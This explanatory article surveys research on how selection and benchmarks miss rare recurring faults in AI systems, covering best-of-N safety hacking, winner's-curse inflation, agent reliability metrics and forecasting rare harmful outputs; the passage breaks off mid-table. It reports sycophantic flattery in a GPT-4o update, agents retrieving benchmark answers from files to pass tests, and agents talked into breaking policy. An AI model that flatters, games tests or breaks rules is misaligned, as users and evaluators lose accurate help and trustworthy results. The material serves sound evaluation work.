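Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems, 10% of which have a fault that appears on one input in 10,000, and no candidate makes any other mistake. The developer tests each candidate on 1,000 random cases and keeps the candidates that never fail. A faulty candidate passes if none of its cases contains the trigger, which happens about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). All 900 sound candidates pass, and so do about 90 of the 100 faulty ones, so the faulty share only falls from 10% to 9.1%.

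The person choosing may also be attracted to something in the faulty candidates, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. If the shortcut behind the fault makes a system twice as likely to be picked, the 90 faulty survivors count as 180, against 900 sound ones. The chance that the winner is faulty is then about 17%, compared with the 10% share of faulty systems in the original pool. If a faulty system wins and is used a million times a day, the fault would appear in about 100 of those uses.

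| Test cases, all passed | Chance that the winner is faulty, if the fault brings no advantage | Same, if it doubles the chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Random testing works if the test is large enough, but 30,000 cases per candidate is a lot to run. A single case containing the trigger would expose every faulty candidate, if someone thought to include it.

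The number of winners also matters. If 1,000 customers each pick a winner from a separate pool, about 170 of them will get a faulty system. If they all buy the same winner, the expected number is the same, but there is a 17% chance that all 1,000 have the fault and an 83% chance that none does.

Choosing the faulty system can still be the right decision. Suppose its shortcut also lets it handle one more in every 1,000 ordinary requests correctly. At a million uses a day, that is 1,000 extra successes against 100 failures, so the fault is worth accepting unless a failure does more than ten times as much harm as a success does good. If the fault is worth accepting, the average score favours the right system, but only someone who knows about the fault can do this calculation.

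### Faults that every candidate has

Screening can only help if some candidates lack the fault. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when several models learn from one dataset. In one case it describes, a small group of qualified people happens to be missing from the data. The data then contain no evidence that sets this group apart, so all the models may reject its members while remaining accurate overall.

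If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random dataset of n people includes no one from it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up one in 10,000 people and a dataset of 10,000, that probability is 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes a dataset of about 46,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid the need for extra data.

Other failures depend on chance events during training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data can help with these. For training methods that meet a certain stability condition, the chance that every retrained model fails the same person falls exponentially with the number of models. A developer who finds a fault could therefore retrain a few times to see whether it returns. If it always does, picking the best of 100 versions built from the same data won't remove it.

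The proofs concern yes-or-no classifiers, and the paper doesn't measure how often language models miss a group for this reason.

### Picking the best of many answers

Some AI products make a similar choice for every request. A language model writes several answers, a safety filter removes those it considers harmful, and a ranking model picks the one it rates highest from those left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that generating more answers can make the final one less safe.

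In the worst case, a share ε of all answers is unsafe but passes the filter, and the ranking model ranks these answers above every safe one. The chance that the product shows an unsafe answer is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, where N is the number of answers it generates. If ε is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. Even if the filter's average error is very small, a large enough N makes an unsafe choice almost certain.

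The researchers then tested a real pipeline by giving a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 714 harmful requests and collecting 256 answers to each. One model filtered the answers, another ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the winning answer was unsafe. With a ranking model called Beaver, the share of unsafe winning answers rose from 9.1% when the pipeline drew one answer per request to 13.4% when it drew 256. With another ranking model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

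Beaver and Skywork ranked the same answers after the same filter, so the filter's accuracy could not have predicted the difference in their failure rates. In 1.6% of cases, only unsafe answers passed the filter. In the remaining failures, an unsafe answer outranked a safe one, which happened more than twice as often with Beaver (11.7% of cases) as with Skywork (5.3%).

The experiment selects answers rather than whole systems, and its classifier can make mistakes. But a developer who drops the candidates that fail a safety test and releases the most popular of the rest follows the same two steps. The safety of the result depends on whether the popular candidates are the ones the test wrongly passed.

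### The winner's curse

The top scorer in a comparison usually looks better than it is, because luck often helped raise its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 16 systems all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a buyer tests each on 100 questions. Each score will typically be off by about four points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 16 will score about 87% on average. If the buyer requires 85%, there is about an 89% chance that at least one system will qualify, although none has a true accuracy that high.

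The winner's curse is stronger when a system improves itself by repeated selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection.

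When the loops used 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on the 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions automatically, also overstated its gains. On a task of sorting questions by type, with 16 questions for selection, it reported a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. On school maths problems, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that had become 0.9 points worse.

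Selection still helped, producing a large improvement of 19.2 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't do better over whole runs. When the researchers accepted only statistically significant improvements, the loops lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on the question-sorting task. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and took about a tenth as much testing as the loop, although single estimates were off by about 6 points.

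A fresh test of that size corrects the average but gives almost no information about rare faults. It has a 0.6% chance of including a trigger that appears in one input in 10,000. Repeated selection may also make such a fault more common. In the screening example, suppose the developer builds each new pool of candidates from the previous winners, the fault makes a candidate twice as likely to be selected in each round, and no test catches it. The odds that a candidate is faulty then double each round, from 1:9 to 16:9 after four rounds, when 64% of the pool has the fault.

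That calculation is hypothetical. Hu and Tang didn't look for rare faults or test AI agents. They studied only written instructions for models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Scores for someone else's workload

Even an accurate average can mislead a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the way AI systems do very well on some tasks and badly on others that seem similar. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyses how this affects organisations that choose systems by public scores. He shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

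The arithmetic is simple. Let eᵢ be the system's error rate on task i, bᵢ the task's share of the benchmark, and wᵢ its share of the buyer's work. The buyer's real error rate minus the benchmark error rate is

Σᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ) eᵢ.

Suppose the benchmark gives equal weight to two tasks, and a system has error rates of 2% on one and 18% on the other. Its benchmark error rate is 10%. A buyer who spends 80% of their use on the harder task gets an error rate of 14.8%, and one who spends 80% on the easier task gets 5.2%. If buyers are split evenly between these two patterns of use, their average error rate matches the benchmark's 10%, but no buyer's own rate does.

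Choosing by score can also lead buyers to the wrong system. A rival with an error rate of 11% on both tasks scores worse on the benchmark, but is better for anyone who devotes more than about 56% of their use to the harder task.

Buyers with similar workloads make the same mistake. If 200 law firms all use the system mainly for the harder task, all 200 get an error rate of 14.8% after choosing it on a published rate of 10%. Their errors also fall on the same kind of work, so clients who move from one firm to another may get the same bad advice. But one firm's audit of its own work would also be informative for the other 199. Gans recommends that organisations check their mix of tasks before choosing a system, and that providers publish error rates by task category so that buyers can apply their own weights.

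*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an earlier version of the theory, argues that users tend to run into a system's weaknesses more often than a benchmark suggests. It compares the system to a bridge with equal numbers of short, safe spans of 2 metres and long, dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres.

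In the full model, questions lie along a line, and the system has the correct answers at scattered points. It estimates the answers in between, with an average squared error proportional to the distance between the two nearest known points. If the points are scattered at random, a random question falls in a gap that is on average twice the mean length. A benchmark that counts every gap equally therefore shows only half the error that users experience. More training data shortens the gaps, but the benchmark still shows only half the error.

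The factor depends on the assumption that users' questions are spread evenly. Real users may mostly ask about common subjects, which training data covers best. In that case, a benchmark with many obscure questions would make the system look worse than it is in practice. Gans's general formula allows for both cases, but his bridge example illustrates only one.

### From refusal rates to exposure

The same reweighting matters for safety scores. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Refusal rates treat all harmful requests alike, but users make some kinds far more often than others. The researchers suggest estimating exposure as

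(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table uses their refusal rates and frequencies, but the exposure figures are recalculated, because two of the published ones don't follow from the formula. The last column shows what would happen if the model refused exactly 95% of requests in every category.

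| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests answered, per million in total | Same, at a 95% refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 25 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 | 395 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 | 2,965 |

If the model refused all four categories at the same rate, it would still answer about 120 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. An average over the categories would not show this. Improving the score for sexual content by a point would prevent far more harmful replies than improving the self-harm score by a point.

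Exposure is not the same as harm, however, because one reply that encourages self-harm may be worse than thousands of explicit stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and that the buyer's users resemble WildChat's, so a homework app for children would need its own frequencies.

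Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform. On a benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo broke copyright rules in 0.6% of attempts to make it do so. They assume that about 1% of requests are such attempts and that about 0.2% of violations lead to legal action. A platform with 3.6 million requests a year would then face about 0.4 cases a year. At an average of about $31,600 per case, the expected cost is around $14,000 a year. Most such platforms would have no case in a given year, but a severe one could cost $2.9 million. The researchers present these figures as rough illustrations, not predictions.

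The number of users matters too. In simulated conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high. But GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 times as many of these conversations, so its estimated harm per conversation was lower than Claude's. Harm per conversation is the more useful figure for a parent choosing a chatbot, and total harm for a regulator deciding which model to fix first.

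### When every firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off

In a competitive market, each buyer's result depends on other buyers' choices as well as its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm, yet all firms can be worse off once they have all adopted it.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy. Recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

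In this example, three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.465 for the algorithm, so a recruiter puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.5%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

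| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 1.233 each. They would have got 1.241 each if they had kept their recruiters. The loss has two causes. A firm with a better ranking is more likely to take the best applicant from its rival, so part of its gain is the rival's loss. And when both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, without a fresh opinion that might have caught a mistake.

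Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

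Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and they hold for three applicants when errors in judging them are normally distributed. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking has no effect. With 15 applicants and some kinds of error, a firm can do better by using the same algorithm as its rival than by using an equally accurate recruiter.

The losses in their examples are small. Firms lost about 4% in one case, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In the example above, the loss is 0.7%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm would sometimes prefer its recruiter. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm, even though they also share its mistakes.

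In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when firms choose selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best combination of choices would give, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this reassuring, although losing half would be serious for any industry. (Jon Kleinberg, a different researcher, co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

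The guarantee requires that no applicant has a negative value and that, for any two applicants, a ranking is more likely to order them correctly than incorrectly. A recurring fault can break the second requirement. For example, an algorithm that consistently ranks people with a career break below weaker applicants is usually wrong about those pairs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the possible loss then grows with the size of the bias and has no upper limit in the extreme case.

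Raghavan has since become less worried about shared algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one ranking determines all outcomes than when many interacting rankings do. But they accept that a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of applicant, so firms learn less about unusual ones.

An accuracy score can't show any of these effects, because it measures the algorithm as if one firm used it alone. A vendor could simulate its customers hiring from the same pool, with and without the product, and report the average value of all the hires.

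### Evidence that is still missing

No one appears to have published a count of how often the systems that developers release, or that buyers choose, have rare recurring faults. The argument that selection favours such faults relies on mathematical models, experiments with answers and instructions, and single incidents such as the GPT-4o update. The 10% share of faulty candidates and the doubled chance of being picked in the screening example are assumptions, and the real figures could be much lower.

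Developers could measure how common a fault is among winners and among all candidates, because they have the candidates they rejected. They would need to test the released and rejected systems for the same faults. Those faults shouldn't come from complaints about the released systems, since the winner would then have every fault on the list. Faults found in competitors' products would be a fairer sample. Telling a fault rate of 17% among winners from one of 10% among all candidates would take about 180 releases, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

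## Running AI agents on the same task many times

Comparing the faults of released and rejected systems requires a test that reveals recurring failures. The simplest is to give a system the same task several times and see whether it fails every time. This is especially useful for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks themselves, such as changing a flight booking or issuing a refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures based on repeated and varied runs and applies them to agents built on 15 models.

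### Twelve measures in four groups

The Princeton University researchers took their four groups from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, broken tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

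The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with the agent talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made some of its tools fail and changed the format of its data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

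The ranges in the table come from Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from the two benchmarks. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Group | Measure | What it compares or counts | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of one task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | How often the agent takes each kind of action | 0.77–0.90 |
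| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of its actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
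| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against confidence in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Squared error of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability (the average of the first three groups) rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

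Reliability improves less than accuracy across the 15 agents, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but even the least accurate agent has a high reliability score, which leaves less room to improve. The most accurate agent is 76% closer to perfect accuracy than the least accurate one, and 52% closer to perfect reliability.

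The test of broken tools was also mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail, but the published pseudocode then tries up to three times to recover each call, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls during a task has roughly a 19% chance of seeing any fault. Near-perfect scores on this measure are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

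### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Outcome consistency is the most relevant of the twelve measures to recurring failures. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

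The metric averages this figure over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose agent X succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent Y always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Chance of eight successes in a row on a random task | 17% | 80% |
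| Chance of at least one success in three attempts | 99% | 80% |
| Chance that a second attempt fails, given that the first failed | 20% | 100% |

Rabanser and colleagues call an agent like Y "far more manageable" because its failures fall on a fixed set of tasks. That is true for someone who knows which tasks those are.

If an airline receives 10,000 requests a day, spread evenly over 100 kinds, either agent fails about 2,000 of them on the first attempt. If the customers notice and ask again, X leaves about 400 requests unresolved after the second attempt and 80 after the third. Y still leaves 2,000, and other airlines that use Y have trouble with the same 20 kinds.

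If the airline knows the 20 kinds, it can send those requests to its staff and let Y handle the other 8,000 without a mistake. It can't do this with X, which could fail on any request, so Y is the better choice for an airline that has the list. Without the list, Y is worse wherever a second attempt by X could have solved the problem. A second attempt doesn't help if X has already cancelled the wrong booking or if nobody notices the mistake.

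The consistency score doesn't show which of Y's tasks fail, or how many. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The dashboard also has a page for each agent on each benchmark, which colours each task's cell by consistency. A task that failed in all five runs therefore looks the same as one that succeeded in all five.

New York City's chatbot for businesses gave illegal advice, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that low outcome consistency would have revealed that it answered the same question differently for different people. But if it had given every business owner the same illegal advice, its consistency would have been perfect. The researchers list a way to separate errors that a retry fixes from lasting blind spots as future work.

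### How often a second attempt fails

Real agents can be much closer to Y than to X. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. An agent with the same accuracy on every task would score about 0.48 over five runs. (Its long-run figure would be 0.35, but in five runs some tasks come out all successes or all failures by luck.)

These two numbers give a rough estimate of how often a retry fails. The average of p(1 − p) over the observed runs is (1 − 0.829)/4, or 0.043. Multiplying by 5/4 to correct for having only five runs gives 0.053, the chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds. GPT-5.5 fails 20.5% of first attempts, so both attempts fail 15.2% of the time. A retry after a failure therefore fails about 74% of the time.

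Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives accuracy of 60.3% and consistency of 0.795, and the same calculation yields 84%. The newer model fails less often, but when it fails, it usually fails again. Both estimates rest on only 26 tasks. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, so products that leave it on may behave more like X.

The chance of a repeated failure is also more informative than consistency when accuracy is high. If X and Y both succeeded 99% of the time, their consistency scores would be 0.96 and 1, which most buyers would consider equal. But after a failure, X would fail a second attempt 1% of the time, while Y would fail it 100% of the time.

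The team has corrected its consistency formula. The original version gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. The same result now scores 0.36, although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. If evaluators publish the number of successes for each task, readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Listing the tasks that always fail

A consistency score would be much more useful with a list of the tasks that failed every time. Five runs per task give only a provisional list. A task that fails all five could still have a success rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. If it fails 20 more times, that upper limit drops to 11%. If an agent failed all five attempts on 33 of GAIA's 165 questions, rerunning those 33 questions 20 times each would take 660 attempts, on top of the original 825.

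The evaluator should then check the answer key. An agent that handles a request correctly will fail every time if the official answer is wrong, and almost half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had errors. Consistent success can be misleading too. Princeton found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their working folder or in copies on the web, and has since blocked access to both.

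Finding out what the failing tasks have in common is harder. The rewording test could help, but the researchers report only the ratio of average accuracy after rewording to average accuracy before it. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is 1. Results for each task would show which ones fail in every wording. If a refund request is among them, the evaluator could find the trigger by changing the fare, the payment method and the date until the failure goes away.

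Agents can't be relied on to list the tasks they fail. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard had a discrimination score of 0.54. Calibration has improved in recent models, so an agent may correctly estimate that it fails about a fifth of the time without being able to identify which tasks it fails.

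### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of overall reliability because violations are a tail risk, which an average would hide. If safety were one of four equally weighted groups, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. The researchers instead treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that allows no decline.

But their safety score is itself an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracts the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and high ones as 1. An agent that wipes a customer's records in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench although it broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6.

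Counting violations separately by severity avoids this problem, and the paper includes these counts for τ-bench. High-severity violations were rare, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use the results, including procurement specialists. The January draft appears to be the only version so far.

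According to Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of attempts per task as a setting that evaluators can raise to reduce uncertainty, at greater cost. It distinguishes variation in scores caused by randomness between attempts from variation caused by the choice of tasks. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each task as well as averages, and mentions worst-case behaviour as a possible focus for high-stakes assessments.

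The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also wanted evaluators to vary the instructions and conditions, record agents' confidence, and report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were.

Repeated runs add little to an estimate of an agent's average score when it consistently fails the same tasks. If τ-bench's 26 tasks are a random sample of airline requests, GPT-5.5's score has a standard error of about 7.9 points with one run per task and 6.8 with five, and more runs cannot reduce it below about 6.5. Running 52 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 5.6. NIST's view of repetition as a trade-off is therefore reasonable for estimating averages, but evaluators have to repeat tasks to find the ones that always fail.

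The researchers also asked for the variance between runs of each task. Like their consistency score, this variance on its own can't distinguish a task that always succeeds from one that always fails, because it is zero for both. The draft already suggests reporting the results for each task, which would distinguish them. NIST's separate statistical guide, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), also estimates the difficulty of each test item, using results from 22 models.

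NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to sources including AI 800-2 and Rabanser and colleagues.

### What buyers can ask for

A company that is choosing an agent can ask the vendor for more than its average score:

- the number of successes and attempts for each task, under the original wording and each rewording
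- the tasks that failed every time, with a note on whether someone has checked the answer key
- the number of rule violations at each level of severity
- the exact version of the system, including its instructions and tools, that produced the results

The list of failing tasks can go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, documents or tools change. A buyer could therefore contractually require the vendor to rerun the tasks after every update.

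Vendors have good reason not to publish the list, because attackers could use it. They could instead give it to customers in confidence, as researchers have given registries invented package names. A developer could also train its agent on the listed tasks, which would shorten the list without fixing the underlying fault. Buyers can guard against this by testing the agent on new variations of the tasks. NIST published a draft method in August 2026 for companies that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

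Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require a minimum consistency score before they let an agent do real work. Organisations would also need to require a minimum accuracy, because an outcome consistency threshold of 0.75 alone would admit the agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time and exclude one that succeeds 71% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should be stricter for agents that act without a person's approval. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but a poor choice for handling refunds alone.

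### What a fixed list of tasks can't reveal

GAIA and the cleaned version of τ-bench together have 191 tasks, too few to include most rare triggers of failure. Repeating a task can reveal only failures that the task can trigger. If an agent fails a task once in 10,000 attempts, for example, running it many times can reveal this, but five runs will almost always miss it.

These benchmarks miss some failures. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could travel to a family funeral and claim the discount afterwards, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages when it refused his claim. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The safety check covers unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and agents that customers talk into breaking policy. A chatbot that gives wrong advice without changing the database could pass both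 in all five of five runs.

The researchers also stopped each GAIA task after ten minutes and each τ-bench task after five, but some faults take longer to develop. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it became argumentative and emotional in long ones. The τ-bench tasks run in isolation, so they can't show what happens when thousands of copies of an agent use the same booking system during a storm.

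## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Repeating a task shows how often a system fails on that task, but a widely used system also meets inputs that no test included. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each of a small set of inputs is to produce a given behaviour (its elicitation probability), and uses the results to forecast how a model will behave on the worst of a much larger set. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. The method can give a warning even if the model never misbehaved in the test, because an input that has produced only good replies may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that someone who keeps trying to get around a model's safeguards will probably succeed eventually, which makes tests before release much less useful if a single failure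 could be catastrophic.

### Ten scores and a straight line

The method has five steps (log is the natural logarithm throughout):

1. Collect m test inputs, such as 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each input, for example by running the model on it many times and counting the bad replies.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score: 0.01% becomes −2.22, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
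4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the log of its rank as a share of the test. Out of 1,000 inputs, the highest score stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth for the top 1 in 100. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs in real use. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

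Suppose the tenth-worst of 1,000 test inputs has p = 0.01% and the worst has p = 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, over a tenfold increase in inputs. If the scores lie on a straight line, −log p falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase.

| Inputs | −log p of the worst input | Score ψ | p of the worst input | Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per input |
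|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 (test) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5% | over 99.9% |

The line gives a p of 5% at a million inputs, because equal steps in the score multiply p by smaller and smaller factors as p gets larger. If p instead kept rising tenfold as it did within the test, it would reach 100% at a million inputs.

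The last column assumes that the line describes all the inputs, not only the top ten. The average failure rate is then about eight in a million. An ordinary evaluation, with one reply to each of the 1,000 inputs, would have a 99% chance of finding no failures in this model.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of the n inputs in real use, and let Q(n) be the value of p that one input in n reaches or exceeds.

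Worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ), and its forecast is Q(n). In the example, the forecast is 2% for 100,000 inputs.

Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs with p above a chosen level τ. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the n′ for which Q(n′) = τ, and the forecast share is 1/n′. In the example, the model would fail more than 10% of the time on about one input in 6.6 million.

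Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to every input:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single input is very dangerous. In the example with 100,000 inputs, the worst input fails only 2% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure is 54%. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure for harms that are serious even if they happen only once. Behaviour frequency is a closer measure of recurring failure because it counts only the inputs that regularly produce the behaviour.

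### Why the scores should form a line

Extreme value theory studies record values, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of curves. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum stays below x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ and β set the curve's position and width. The chance that the maximum exceeds x is 1 minus this, which is almost exactly exp(−(x − μ)/β) when x is large. The log of that expression is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. The original scores have the same kind of tail, so the log of the fraction of scores above x should also fall on a straight line when x is large.

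The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, but Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption by analogy with training. As a language model trains on more text, its loss (the average −log of the probability it gives to the correct next word) falls as a power of the amount of training. Taking the worst of n inputs is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst input might fall as a power of n. In the example, it is proportional to n to the power −0.125. This is a plausible guess that needs experimental evidence.

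### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, they tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many as they tested. They compared this method, which fits a line to the ten highest test scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all of them.

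| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
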